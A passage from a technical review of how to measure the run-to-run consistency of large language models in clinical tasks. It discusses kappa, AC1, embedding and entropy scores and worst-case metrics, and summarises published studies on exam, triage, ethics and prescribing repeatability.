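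Pairwise disagreement avoids the problem with $k$, but it is an average, so it cannot distinguish tool A from tool B. The difference matters because a hospital could look for what tool B's unstable cases have in common and send similar cases to a doctor. That would not work for tool A, which is equally unstable on every case.

### When kappa misleads

Some agreement happens by luck. A tool that ignored the patient's details and returned "admit" at random on 90% of runs would still agree with itself on 82% of pairs. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

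$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{P}-P_e}{1-P_e}, \qquad P_e = \sum_j p_j^2$$

Here $\bar{P}$ is the average pairwise agreement and $p_j$ is the share of all outputs that fall in category $j$. Kappa is 1 when all runs agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. Statisticians designed it for several people rating the same cases, and LLM researchers apply it by treating each run as a rater.

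Correcting for chance makes kappa depend on the mix of cases, much as the ICC does. Suppose a tool gives its usual answer for each patient on 90% of runs, and that answer is "admit" for half of the patients and "send home" for the rest. Average agreement is 0.82, the agreement expected by chance is 0.50, and kappa is 0.32/0.50, or 0.64. If the usual answer is "admit" for every patient, the tool is just as steady on each patient and average agreement is still 0.82, but the agreement expected by chance rises to 0.82 and kappa falls to zero.

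Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative assessment of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 for structured ultrasound reporting*, obtained such a result. They gave both models 215 free-text ultrasound reports on adnexal masses, which are growths beside the uterus, and ran each report three times at temperature 0.7. The models had to rewrite each report in a structured form, and radiologists graded the structure on a three-point scale. GPT-4's grade was the same on all three runs for 84.2% of reports, yet its kappa was −0.005. For DeepSeek-R1 the figures were 81.4% and 0.138. (These figures concern the grade for structure only, and Zhang and colleagues used a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.)

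A rough reconstruction explains GPT-4's kappa. About 34 of its 215 reports had mixed grades across the three runs, but the majority grade was "structured" for all but one report. Nearly all the mixed reports therefore had one faulty run and two structured ones, so about 5% of all outputs were faulty. With so few faults, about 90% of pairs of runs would agree by chance, and roughly 89% actually agreed.

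Zhang and colleagues attribute the near-zero kappa to the skewed grades and prefer the raw agreement rates, which they say indicate "excellent practical reproducibility". They are right that a kappa near zero does not mean the runs usually disagreed. But it does mean that the faults did not cluster on particular reports, so a fault on one run would not help predict a fault on the next. The raw rates also make the runs look more repeatable than they were, because one report in six received different grades across three runs. Zhang and colleagues' other measure, modal agreement, requires only that two of the three runs match. On a three-point scale, it fails only if each run gets a different grade, and with two possible answers it can never fail.

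The same paradox appears with newer models. In *AI in Hand and Wrist Radiography*, Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026) showed X-rays of 50 broken wrists to five models available in March 2026, with five runs per case. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent, detecting the fracture on 249 of 250 runs, but its kappa was about zero, the lowest of the five. Grok 4.1 had a higher kappa, 0.130, even though it detected the fracture on only 39.6% of runs and the share of fractures it detected varied between 32% and 52% from one run to the next.

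A model can also have a high kappa and still answer poorly. When Güler and colleagues asked whether the fracture extended into the joint, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.782, the highest in the study. It was right on 52.4% of runs, whereas always giving the more common answer would have been right on 62%.

Some researchers replace kappa with Gwet's AC1, which estimates lucky agreement differently. For two categories, where $p$ is the share of outputs in one of them,

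$$\text{AC1} = \frac{\bar{P}-2p(1-p)}{1-2p(1-p)}$$

By this formula, Gemini's fracture result is 0.99. The tool that usually admits everyone and the tool that ignores the patient and picks "admit" at random on nine runs in ten both get 0.78, because their outputs look the same. Kappa is zero for both, which is at least a sign that the answers may be random. *Inter-rater reliability of stress signatures in exfoliated primary dentition*, a study of growth lines in milk teeth, reports both coefficients because AC1 is generally higher and has no accepted thresholds.

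The choice of coefficient can change how strong the agreement appears. When raters scored LLM answers about an aggressive thyroid cancer, *Performance of leading large language models in adhering to clinical guidelines* found ICCs of 0.34 to 0.44, which it called poor to moderate. AC2, the weighted form of AC1, was 0.61 to 0.73 on the same scores. Most scores lay between 3.7 and 4.6 on a five-point scale, so there was little real difference between answers, which lowers the ICC.

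With numerical scores, the ICC also depends on whether it describes one run or an average of several. *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models*, which is not a medical study, reports a typical ICC of 0.93 for single answers and 0.99 for the average of the repeats. All the answers were identical for only 71% of its prompts. Averaging raises the ICC most for inconsistent models. Llama-3.1-8B had a single-answer ICC of 0.54, and by the standard formula the average of five such answers would have an ICC of 0.85. *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, which had LLMs score clinical summaries five times, uses an ICC for the average of five runs. That is appropriate for a tool that averages five runs before it shows a result, but the single-run ICC applies when a nurse asks once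 and sees one answer.

### Scoring free text

Shyr and colleagues score the text directly, without using categories. They ran each exam question and rare disease case 100 times per prompt on ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.2-1B. They set the temperature to 0.5 and limited sampling to the 30 most likely tokens. The five prompts asked for general step-by-step deduction, a list of candidate diagnoses, associations between symptoms and diseases, disease mechanisms, or Bayesian updating of probabilities.

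Their semantic scores use an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a separate model computes to represent a text. Texts about similar things get lists that point in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between two lists is 1 when the directions are the same and −1 when they are opposite. With $R$ runs whose embeddings are $e_1,\dots,e_R$, the semantic repeatability score averages the cosine over all pairs of runs and rescales it to lie between 0 and 1:

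$$\bar{S} = \frac{2}{R(R-1)}\sum_{r<s}\cos(e_r,e_s), \qquad \tilde{S} = \frac{\bar{S}+1}{2}$$

To measure semantic reproducibility, Shyr and colleagues first average the 100 embeddings for each prompt. They then average the cosine similarity over all pairs of the five averages and rescale the result in the same way.

The internal scores use the probabilities from which the model draws each token. If $\pi_{r,i}(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $i$ of run $r$, the entropy at that position is

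$$H_{r,i} = -\sum_{v}\pi_{r,i}(v)\log_2 \pi_{r,i}(v)$$

Entropy is zero when one token is certain and reaches log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits, when all 30 tokens are equally likely. Averaging over every position and every run gives $\bar{H}$, and the internal repeatability score is

$$\tilde{H} = 1-\frac{\bar{H}}{\log_2 30}$$

Internal reproducibility replaces $\bar{H}$ with the average absolute difference in mean entropy between pairs of prompts.

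For ChatGPT-4, the Bayesian prompt gave higher semantic repeatability on both sets of cases. In all three models, the scores varied less on the rare disease cases than on the exam questions. Shyr and colleagues suggest that complex cases narrow the range of possible outputs, or that the models used generic reasoning because these unpublished cases were not in their training data. They conclude that developers need to measure repeatability separately for each intended use.

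Shyr and colleagues found that neither property correlated with accuracy, but they tested this only for ChatGPT-4 on the exam questions, using grades that physicians had given to ChatGPT-4's answers in an earlier study. For four of the five prompts, repeatability did not differ significantly between questions answered correctly and incorrectly. For the remaining prompt, which asked about symptom associations, correct answers had higher internal repeatability. Atil and colleagues, who compared chosen options instead of embeddings, found a strong positive correlation between a model's median accuracy and the share of questions on which all ten runs agreed, at least when the prompt included solved examples.

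When answers fall into categories, accuracy limits how often runs can disagree. Two runs agree whenever both are correct, so if a tool has average accuracy $a$, its runs must agree in at least $a^2$ of pairs. At 95% accuracy, pairwise disagreement cannot exceed about 10%. At 70% accuracy the limit is 51%, which rules out very little.

### What similarity scores miss

An embedding score is useful only if clinically different answers score clearly lower than equivalent ones. Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, compared three embedding models on short medical phrases. The table shows cosine similarities from the model they chose, which was trained on medical text.

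| First phrase | Second phrase | Same meaning? | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| History of diabetes | No history of diabetes | No | 0.97 |
| Evidence of tumour | No evidence of tumour | No | 0.96 |
| Stage II cancer | Stage 2 cancer | Yes | 0.92 |
| Heart attack | Myocardial infarction | Yes | 0.88 |
| Liver metastases | Metastatic lesion in liver | Yes | 0.79 |

Both pairs of opposites score higher than all three pairs of equivalents, so no cut-off could accept the equivalents and reject the opposites. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) gives a likely reason: the field usually defines similarity mainly by topic, and a report that finds a tumour is on the same topic as one that rules it out.

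Averaging and rescaling make contradictions even harder to detect. Suppose a tool reports "evidence of tumour" on 90 runs and "no evidence of tumour" on ten. About 18% of pairs contradict each other. If those pairs have a cosine of 0.96 and the rest have a cosine of 1, the average is 0.993, which Shyr and colleagues' rescaling raises to 0.996. An even split between the two findings would still score 0.99 after rescaling. Shyr and colleagues used a different embedding model, MedEmbed-Large-v1, so these figures don't estimate the errors in their results. They acknowledge that the results may depend on the embedding.

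The evidence on changed doses is less direct. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested 13 embedding models on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number, such as 20% and 5%. The models placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test used financial text and required more than detecting that a number had changed. Still, an embedding that barely captures which side of a threshold a number falls on is poorly suited to distinguishing 75 mg of aspirin from 300 mg.

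*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026), which uses cosine similarity to study robustness to prompt changes, lists negation, timing and disease stage among the details that the score may miss, so a model can look robust while getting them wrong. *QureRadEmbed* (2026) trains an embedding on radiology reports with explicit weight on such details, which may help distinguish findings that differ in side, severity or measurement.

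An LLM can score similarity instead, but the tester has to check its scores too. *Semantic Similarity in Radiology Reports via LLMs and NER* (2025) asked LLMs to score the similarity of pairs of radiology reports out of ten, where the second report differed only by an added or removed "no". LLaMA 3.1, the best model tested, still tended to score these pairs too high. Current models are much stronger, and a narrower question, such as whether two answers give the same drug at the same dose, would probably also help.

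Spaanderman and colleagues recommend categorical variables wherever negation or uncertainty matters. For free-text advice, that means extracting the urgency, diagnosis, drug, dose and side of the body from each output and comparing them field by field, using the counts described above. This takes more work than computing an embedding, but a clinician can check the result.

### What token entropy measures

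Shyr and colleagues' internal score has a different flaw, which is that it doesn't compare one run with another. It measures how widely the model spread probability across possible tokens at each position, averaged over the text. The average gives a decisive word no more weight than any other.

In a 200-token answer, a model might be certain of every token except one, where it is equally likely to write "emergency" or "family". That token has an entropy of 1 bit, so the average is 0.005 bits and the internal repeatability score is 0.999. Yet half of all pairs of runs give the man opposite advice. A second tool always sends him to the emergency department but chooses evenly between two synonyms at every second token. Its average entropy is 0.5 bits and its score is 0.90, so it ranks below the first tool even though its advice never changes.

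Entropy can still help developers, because a high value at a token shows where an answer may diverge, even within a single run. But it requires access to the token probabilities and measures agreement only indirectly. Internal reproducibility is even less direct, since two prompts that always produced opposite advice would score a perfect 1 if their average entropies were equal.

The semantic reproducibility score averages the embeddings within each prompt before comparing prompts, which removes most of the variation between runs. In metrology, reproducibility includes that variation. A tool that chose between two diagnoses by coin toss under all five prompts would have nearly the same average embedding for each, so it would look highly reproducible. The averaging may partly explain why the smallest model, Llama 3.2-1B, scored best. Shyr and colleagues offer another explanation, that a small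 model has less capacity to overfit to patterns in a particular prompt.

### Worst cases

Agreement measures don't distinguish harmless disagreements from dangerous ones, or show whether the shared answer is correct. Two other measures reflect the risk of a bad run. The first, pass^k, is the probability that all $k$ runs on a case are correct, averaged over the cases. If each run on a case is correct with probability $p$, the pass^k for that case is $p^k$.

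Pass^k, the chance that all $k$ attempts at a case succeed, distinguishes between two hypothetical tools that each scored 80 out of 100. The first fails the same 20 cases every time, while the second has a one-in-five chance of failing each case on any run. At $k=1$ both have a pass^k of 80%. At $k=10$ the first still has 80%, but the second has 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. The similarly named pass@k, common in programming tests, is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. It rises with $k$ and suits tasks where someone can check the attempts and keep the one that works.

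When a tester has made $n$ runs on a case and $c$ were correct, the unbiased estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible sets of $k$ runs that contain only correct ones:

$$\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If eight out of ten runs are correct, the estimated probability that three runs are all correct ($k=3$) is 56/120, or 47%. Cubing 0.8 would give 51%, but that method gives slightly too high an estimate on average.

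Atil and colleagues ran models ten times at temperature 0 and reported their "worst possible accuracy", the share of questions a model answered correctly on every run. On college mathematics, GPT-4o's median accuracy was 69%, but its worst possible accuracy was only 44%. For Llama-3-70B, the figures were 54.5% and 22%.

Pass^k only works for answers marked right or wrong, so answers scored on a scale need worst-at-k instead. This is the expected lowest score among $k$ responses drawn at random from those collected. Suppose nine of ten responses score 0.8 and one scores 0.1. A draw of three includes the low-scoring response 30% of the time, so worst-at-3 is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.59. Worst-at-1 is the average, 0.73, and worst-at-10 is 0.1.

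In *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) applied worst-at-k to 60 clinical cases, two for each of 30 criteria such as recognising critical illness or avoiding fatal drug interactions. Six models each produced ten responses per case at temperature 1.0, and DeepSeek-R1, one of the six, scored all the responses between 0 and 1. DeepSeek-R1's worst-at-k was about 0.6 to 0.8 for one to three responses and about 0.4 for ten. OpenAI's o3 also fell to about 0.4 by five responses. Scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B fell by two-thirds by ten responses, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet ended below 0.1. MedGPT, a specialised medical model, did best but still lost about a third. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), worst-case scores also fell by a third on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations.

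All six models date from mid-2025 or earlier and several have newer successors, so their ranking is weak evidence of how current products compare. The study's first-listed author works for Medlinker, which makes MedGPT, and one of the competing models did the scoring.

Scoring errors can make worst-at-k look too low. If the judge wrongly gave a zero to one good response in 20, 40% of cases would get at least one false zero in ten responses, even if all ten were identical. A tester can estimate this effect by having the judge score the same response several times.

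A low worst-at-k, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a sign of instability, may simply reflect a low average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.37 or less on all 30 criteria in the main benchmark, so its worst-at-10 was bound to be low. A model that scored 0.1 on every run would be perfectly repeatable and have a worst-at-10 of 0.1. The drop from worst-at-1 to worst-at-10 is more informative about variation, although it can only be small for a model that starts near zero.

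## Repeated-run results for exam answers, triage and treatment choices

When a tool picks an exam option, a triage level or a drug, testers can count disagreements directly, without embeddings or a judge. Some models have given the same answer on every run of every case. At the other extreme, two antibiotic recommendations for the same patient had an 81% chance of differing. Much of that range comes from differences between the tasks, which vary from exam questions with one right answer to decisions on which specialists disagree.

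*Consistency in causal reasoning for large language models in scenarios of HIV antiretroviral treatment* (Prosperi, Rancati and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier simulations of triage at disaster sites, hospitals and ambulance services. In these, identical prompts produced 14% to 21% variability, and changes to the prompt added about 4%. These percentages may not represent the share of patients whose triage level changed, so they are hard to compare with later figures. They do suggest that, for those models, repeating a prompt contributed more variability than changing it.

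### Exam questions

Exam questions are the easiest test of repeatability because each has one correct option, and a model that gives that option most of the probability will seldom choose another. *Evaluating Source-Based Large Language Models for Preclinical Dermatology Education* provides a baseline from December 2024, when several tools answered dermatology questions from the US medical licensing examination three times each. Fleiss' kappa for the chosen option was 0.861 for ChatGPT-4o Mini and 0.684 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user uploads, scored 0.679 without notes and 0.927 with them. The two NotebookLM confidence intervals are far apart, so the notes probably made its answers more stable.

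Newer models have not always been more repeatable. *Comparative performance of GPT-4, GPT-o3, GPT-5, Gemini-3-Flash, and DeepSeek-R1 in ophthalmology question answering* reports kappas over three runs of 0.842 for GPT-4, 0.966 for o3 and 0.668 for GPT-5. GPT-5 is the newest of these three OpenAI models and had the lowest kappa of the five models tested. Agreement fell as the questions became harder, from 0.885 at difficulty level 2 to 0.801 at level 4.

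A much larger study, *Performance of deepseek-R1 and ChatGPT-5.4 thinking* (Niu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), used about 3,900 questions from ten years of a Chinese qualifying examination for laboratory staff. Niu and colleagues gave both models each of the four exam papers three times through their ordinary web pages. They left at least 24 hours between sessions, started new conversations and switched off memory and web search. Accuracy barely changed between sessions. On the first exam paper, DeepSeek-R1 answered 906, 906 and 909 of the 972 questions correctly. Niu and colleagues treat the lack of a significant difference between sessions as a sign of repeatability, but individual answers can change while the total stays steady, as happened when D'Amario and colleagues moved their models to a second computer.

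Niu and colleagues also report kappas of 0.72 to 0.84, which look worse than the 0.861 for ChatGPT-4o Mini in 2024. However, the two studies appear to have calculated kappa on different things. Niu and colleagues define consistency as choosing the same option in all three sessions, but their z-scores fit a kappa based only on whether each answer was right or wrong. With two categories, three sessions and $N$ questions, the standard error of kappa under chance agreement is

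$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{3N}}$$

For the 972 questions in the first paper, the standard error of kappa is 0.0185. Dividing DeepSeek-R1's kappa of 0.724 by this gives 39.1, which matches the published z-score. A kappa based on five options would have had a z-score about twice as large.

The difference matters because DeepSeek-R1 answered more than 90% of questions correctly, which raises chance agreement and lowers kappa, as in the ultrasound study by Zhang and colleagues. Its kappa and accuracy imply that its answer to a question changed between right and wrong in only about 3.4% of pairs of sessions. If the questions had five options and the model chose each equally often, a kappa based on the chosen option would have been between 0.89 and 0.96. Across both models and all four papers, the same calculation implies that the answers to 4% to 9% of questions changed between right and wrong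 at least once in three sessions.

In the largest group of errors, a model got the same question wrong in all three sessions, so asking again would not have exposed the error. The questions came from publicly available past exam papers, and a model that had memorised some of them in training would be more repeatable on this exam than on new patients.

*Evaluating Chain-of-Thought reasoning in large language models for thyroid ultrasound interpretation* reports three runs of four models on TI-RADS, a system that helps radiologists decide which thyroid nodules need a biopsy. The TI-RADS category was highly reproducible for 93% of outputs from Grok-3, 90% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 88% from o3, but only 67% from DeepSeek-R1. For the TI-RADS score, the figure was 18% for DeepSeek-R1 and still 93% for Grok-3. A score can change without moving the nodule into another category, so comparing only categories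 would have missed much of DeepSeek-R1's variation.

### Triage advice

For *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) put 150 patient questions about breathing and lung problems to ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 through their public web pages. A third of the questions called for emergency care. Each model answered every question once between 1 and 5 July 2026 and again between 11 and 15 July, in separate conversations. Respiratory doctors graded the answers without knowing which model or round they came from.

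The two answers were clinically consistent for 94.0% of questions with ChatGPT-5.5, 89.3% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 84.7% with Grok 4.1, so the advice changed in a way that mattered on 6% to 15% of questions. Because the rounds were days apart, some changes may reflect updates by the suppliers. Xiao and colleagues could see only the model name on the screen and do not attribute the differences to chance alone. Their figures are closer to intermediate precision than to repeatability, and intermediate precision is arguably what matters to a patient who asks again the following week.

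ChatGPT-5.5 was both the most consistent model and the safest. On the high-risk questions in the first round, it recommended care that was not urgent enough 8% of the time, compared with 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1.

Triage results depend heavily on how disagreement is defined. *Large language models for late-life depression* compared 30 pairs of repeated answers from each model and found complete consistency in 70% of pairs for ChatGPT, 60% for Gemini and 50% for Doubao, a Chinese chatbot. Major changes in triage advice were much rarer, occurring in one pair for ChatGPT, two for Gemini and four for Doubao. These counts are weak evidence of which model is best, since one pair in 30 (3.3%) is compatible with a true rate as high as 17%.

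### Judgement calls

Some decisions have no agreed right answer. For *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* (2026), Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues wrote 60 medical ethics dilemmas, typically 18 words long, and asked five models to answer each one yes or no, three times at temperature 0. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3-8B never changed an answer, though Claude refused one case on all three runs, leaving it with 59 valid cases. GPT-5 gave the same answer on every run for 95% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro for 90% and DeepSeek-R1 for 85%.

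Llama-3-8B's perfect score is less impressive because this small, older model was heavily biased towards no. Only 17% of its answers were yes, compared with 39% to 44% for the other models.

Mitsuyama and colleagues also asked each model how confident it was. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the highest median confidence, 0.95, but changed its answer on six of the 60 cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported the lowest, 0.75, and never changed an answer. Stated confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether the next run would agree, at least when comparing one model with another.

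Decisions about hospital patients were much less stable. Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, wrote four short cases, each ending in a yes-or-no question:

- whether to transfuse a man with heart failure whose haemoglobin had fallen just below the usual threshold
- whether to restart a woman's blood thinner before she went home after a bleeding ulcer
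- whether to discharge a man recovering from pneumonia when a blood test suggested slightly worse kidney function
- whether to give a woman a short-acting blood thinner while her usual one was paused for a procedure.

The study put each case five times to GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenEvidence, a tool for clinicians that draws on medical literature. All ran at their default settings in spring 2025, and none of the general-purpose models is current.

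Landon and colleagues measured internal consistency, the share of a model's five runs that gave its most common answer. With five yes-or-no answers, this share cannot go below 0.6, because one answer must appear at least three times, although they describe the scale as running from 0 to 1. Six of the 24 combinations of model and case scored 0.6, the minimum. Another six split four to one, and 12 were unanimous.

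Those counts give an overall pairwise disagreement of 25%. OpenEvidence never changed its answer, while Grok 3's answers differed in 55% of pairs, slightly more than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. With only four cases, that figure is rough. Landon and colleagues also counted "I would definitely" and "I would lean toward" as the same recommendation, so some of the reversals may have been between two weak preferences. But the opposing recommendations carried different risks. In the ulcer case, o1 advised against restarting the blood thinner in three runs and in favour in two. Restarting too early risks another bleed, and waiting too long risks a stroke.

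Landon and colleagues did not test any physicians for comparison. They chose these cases partly because clinicians are known to handle them differently, and in a summary for Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, they remark that six clinicians would probably disagree as well. This is a fair point about disagreement between models, but it has little bearing on a model that gives different answers to the same case. The equivalent test for a physician would be to present the same case twice, far enough apart for the physician to have forgotten the first answer.

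Prosperi and colleagues collected ratings from six specialists in medicine and pharmacy on the quality of 60 LLM-written scenarios about HIV drugs. Agreement was moderate, with a Kendall's W of 0.44 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. Each specialist gave one set of ratings, so this study too measures agreement between people. Neither study can show whether the models are less consistent than the doctors they might advise.

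In their main experiment, Prosperi and colleagues tested models on the same 60 scenarios, each ending in a yes-or-no question about drug interactions or side effects. Each model answered five times at default settings. Kappa ranged from 0.32 for Mistral-7B to 0.96 for Llama-3.3-70B, with GPT-4o at 0.77. Some of these runs went through a chat platform that attached earlier questions to each new one, so the inputs were not strictly identical across repeats.

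Llama-3.3-70B was at its most consistent, scoring 0.96, when the team submitted each question separately. That configuration also had the worst match with the answers written alongside the scenarios, with a kappa of 0.15. Those answers are a weak standard, since GPT-4o and Llama wrote them and the specialists gave the scenarios an average of only 3.4 out of 5. Still, the gap between the two scores shows that the model repeated many answers that conflicted with the ones GPT-4o or a Llama model had written.

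Prosperi and colleagues then added a document to the prompt, such as a treatment guideline or a paper on drug interactions. Agreement fell from 0.77 to 0.68 for GPT-4o and from 0.96 to 0.78 for Llama-3.3-70B. The opposite happened with NotebookLM on the dermatology questions, possibly because course notes cover the exam material, while a guideline may be only partly relevant to a particular patient. The longer prompt also asked for a brief explanation as well as a yes or no, so the added document may not explain the whole drop.

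### Treatment choices

In prescription review, models were more repeatable when applying fixed rules than when making judgements. *Performance of large language models in prescription review* tested five models in two rounds and found ICCs from 0.82 for Doubao to 0.95 for Kimi. Doubao and Qwen, the two least consistent models, were stable when checking for the wrong dosage form or route. Their results varied most on drug interactions and on whether a drug suited the diagnosis.

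Yeh, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support*, asked four models to identify kidney-protecting drugs missing from the treatment of 100 invented patients with chronic kidney disease. Each model reviewed every patient three times at temperature 0 and listed any missing drug classes. All three answers matched for 89% of patients with Grok 4.1 Fast, 82% with GPT-5.4, 81% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 60% with DeepSeek R1. DeepSeek R1 gave three different answers for five patients.

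Yeh and colleagues also calculated Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items in the two lists combined. If one run names two drug classes and another names only one of them, the similarity is 1/2. Average similarity ranged from 0.74 for DeepSeek R1 to 0.93 for Grok 4.1 Fast. These averages are higher than the rates of complete agreement because they include partial matches. Neither measure covers the specific drug or dose, so the full recommendations may have varied more.

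The accuracy results in the same study need careful interpretation because Yeh and colleagues took the majority list from three runs as each model's answer. With this majority scoring, Grok 4.1 Fast found 97% of the missing drug classes. A clinician who asks once gets the list from a single run, and for 11% of patients at least one of the three lists was different.

The models also differed where the guideline offers no recommendation. For 20 patients with very advanced kidney disease, the study's own rule was to start a renin-angiotensin system inhibitor, a type of blood pressure drug that also protects the kidneys. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended one for 17 of these patients, GPT-5.4 for 11, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek R1 for two each. GPT-5.4 recommended it for every patient who was not on dialysis and for none who was. Both GPT-5.4's approach and a more cautious one can be defended, but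 a hospital that replaced one model with another would change its advice for many of these patients, even if each model gave the same answers on every run.

Antibiotic choices varied the most. In *Reproducibility of AI-generated antibiotic recommendations in standardised clinical scenarios*, Russo (2026) submitted 12 infection cases 100 times each to ChatGPT-5.2 and OpenEvidence through their official web pages, using default settings. ChatGPT made the same antibiotic choice in all 100 runs for five cases, and OpenEvidence did so for one. In some scenarios, two responses from the same tool had an 81% chance of differing, so the tool must have given at least five different recommendations.

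OpenEvidence was less repeatable than ChatGPT but more accurate. Three infectious disease specialists, who did not know which tool had written each answer, judged 54.8% of OpenEvidence's antibiotic recommendations correct, compared with 35.7% of ChatGPT's. When the treatment length also had to be correct, the figures fell to 33.4% and 19.0%. Running each case 100 times gives precise estimates for that case, but the tools were compared on only 12 infections.

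Russo's figures also imply that at least one of ChatGPT's five unanimous choices was wrong. If all five had been right, at least 5/12 (41.7%) of its recommendations would have been correct, but only 35.7% were. If the specialists graded the same antibiotic the same way each time, ChatGPT recommended the same wrong treatment for at least one patient on all 100 runs.

### Altered inputs

Robustness to typing errors or missing words has to be tested by altering the input, because repeated runs use the same text. Joshi (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, altered the text given to a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, an older medical language model. The models classified the emotion in tweets, identified the type of disease in medical abstracts and answered questions about medical notes. Joshi added typing errors, deleted words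 or replaced them with words that sound similar, such as "decease" for "disease", altering up to half of the characters or words.

Performance improved or fell by less than 5% in 151 of 270 comparisons. It fell by more than that in 104 and dropped below half of its original level in the other 15. Deleting words reduced performance the most. This is partly expected, because a deleted word may be the symptom on which the answer depends, and a different answer could then be right for the description that remains.

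Joshi compared performance scores, not individual answers, so a score could stay the same even if many answers changed. Performance also went up in 38 comparisons, and without repeated runs of the unaltered text it is hard to know how many of those gains were due to chance.

A tester can separate the two effects by running both versions of a note several times. Suppose a tool returns "admit" with probability $p$ for the original note and $q$ for the altered one. Two runs on the original disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, two runs on the altered note with probability $2q(1-q)$, and one run on each with probability $p(1-q)+q(1-p)$. Subtracting the average of the first two from the third leaves

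$$p(1-q)+q(1-p) - \big[p(1-p)+q(1-q)\big] = (p-q)^2$$

If a model gives one of two possible answers with probability 0.9 on both the original note and a version with a typing error, the error has no effect. Single runs on the two versions will still disagree 18% of the time, and a tester may blame the error. If the altered note lowers the probability to 0.6, runs on different versions will disagree 42% of the time, while two runs on the same version will disagree 33% of the time on average. The alteration accounts for the extra nine percentage points.

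Squaring the difference makes modest shifts easy to miss, so testers should also compare how often each answer appears. Prosperi and colleagues cite a study of diabetes cases in which wording that encouraged metformin use raised recommendations for the drug from 12% to 25%. A shift of that size on one case would mean the drug was recommended about twice as often, but would add less than two percentage points to the disagreement.

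### Why the results differ

The published counts can often be converted into the same two disagreement rates. Each range in the table runs from the most repeatable model to the least.

| Study | Choice | Cases, runs and settings | Any-disagreement rate | Pairwise disagreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niu and colleagues | Exam answer, right or wrong | About 3,900 questions; 3 runs; web defaults | 4–9% | 3–6% | 0.72–0.84 |
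| Xiao and colleagues | Advice on lung problems | 150 questions; 2 runs; web defaults | 6–15% | 6–15% | – |
| Mitsuyama and colleagues | Yes or no on ethics | 60 cases; 3 runs; temperature 0 | 0–15% | 0–10% | 0.80–1.00 |
| Prosperi and colleagues | Yes or no on HIV drugs | 60 cases; 5 runs; defaults | – | – | 0.32–0.96 |
| Landon and colleagues | Yes or no on hospital care | 4 cases; 5 runs; web defaults | 0–100% | 0–55% | – |
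| Yeh and colleagues | Missing drug classes | 100 cases; 3 runs; temperature 0 | 11–40% | 7–28% | – |
| Russo | Antibiotic | 12 cases; 100 runs; web defaults | 58–92% | Up to 81% on one case | – |

Repeatability depends on the task, and the clearest evidence comes from models that appear in more than one study. Grok 3 was the most consistent model on thyroid categories and the least consistent on hospital decisions, where it did no better than chance. DeepSeek-R1 had the second-highest kappa on the ophthalmology questions but came last on ethics, thyroid scans and missing kidney drugs. Repeatability tends to fall when the question is harder, guidelines don't cover it or there are more possible answers. Repeatability on exam questions is therefore a poor guide to repeatability in treatment recommendations.

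Models differ in repeatability even when everything else is the same. On Yeh and colleagues' 100 patients, the gap between 89% and 60% is too large to attribute to chance. But rankings don't carry over well between tasks, even within a product family. Grok 4.1 Fast was the most repeatable model in that study, while Grok 4.1 was the least consistent on lung problems and also unstable at detecting wrist fractures in the study by Güler and colleagues. Results also reflect the server running the model. An outside company, Novita, hosted DeepSeek R1 for Yeh and colleagues, who note that they cannot separate the model's effect from the host's.

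Temperature affects accuracy more in some cases than in others. *Temperature-Driven Variability in Emergency Diagnostic Accuracy by a Leading Language Model* reports that accuracy on a case of ascending cholangitis, an infection of the bile ducts, fell from 100% to 70.4% at higher temperatures, while accuracy on carbon monoxide poisoning stayed at 100%. Small temperature changes may make little difference. In *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, eight model configurations gave the same diagnosis at temperatures 0 and 0.1 in 97.5% of 1,536 comparisons, and some of the differences in the other 2.5% could have come from rerunning the model rather than from changing the temperature. The check left out two Claude configurations because the supplier had already retired the pinned versions.

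Temperature 0 is also becoming harder to use. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic* (2026) tested recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, on public FDA documents. Eight of the hosted models rejected the setting, and four from Google accepted it but ignored it, according to Google's documentation. Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at temperature 0 without a reasoning stage and still changed some of its labels. The models assessed paperwork about glucose meters, not patients, but a hospital that uses the same hosted models will face the same restrictions.

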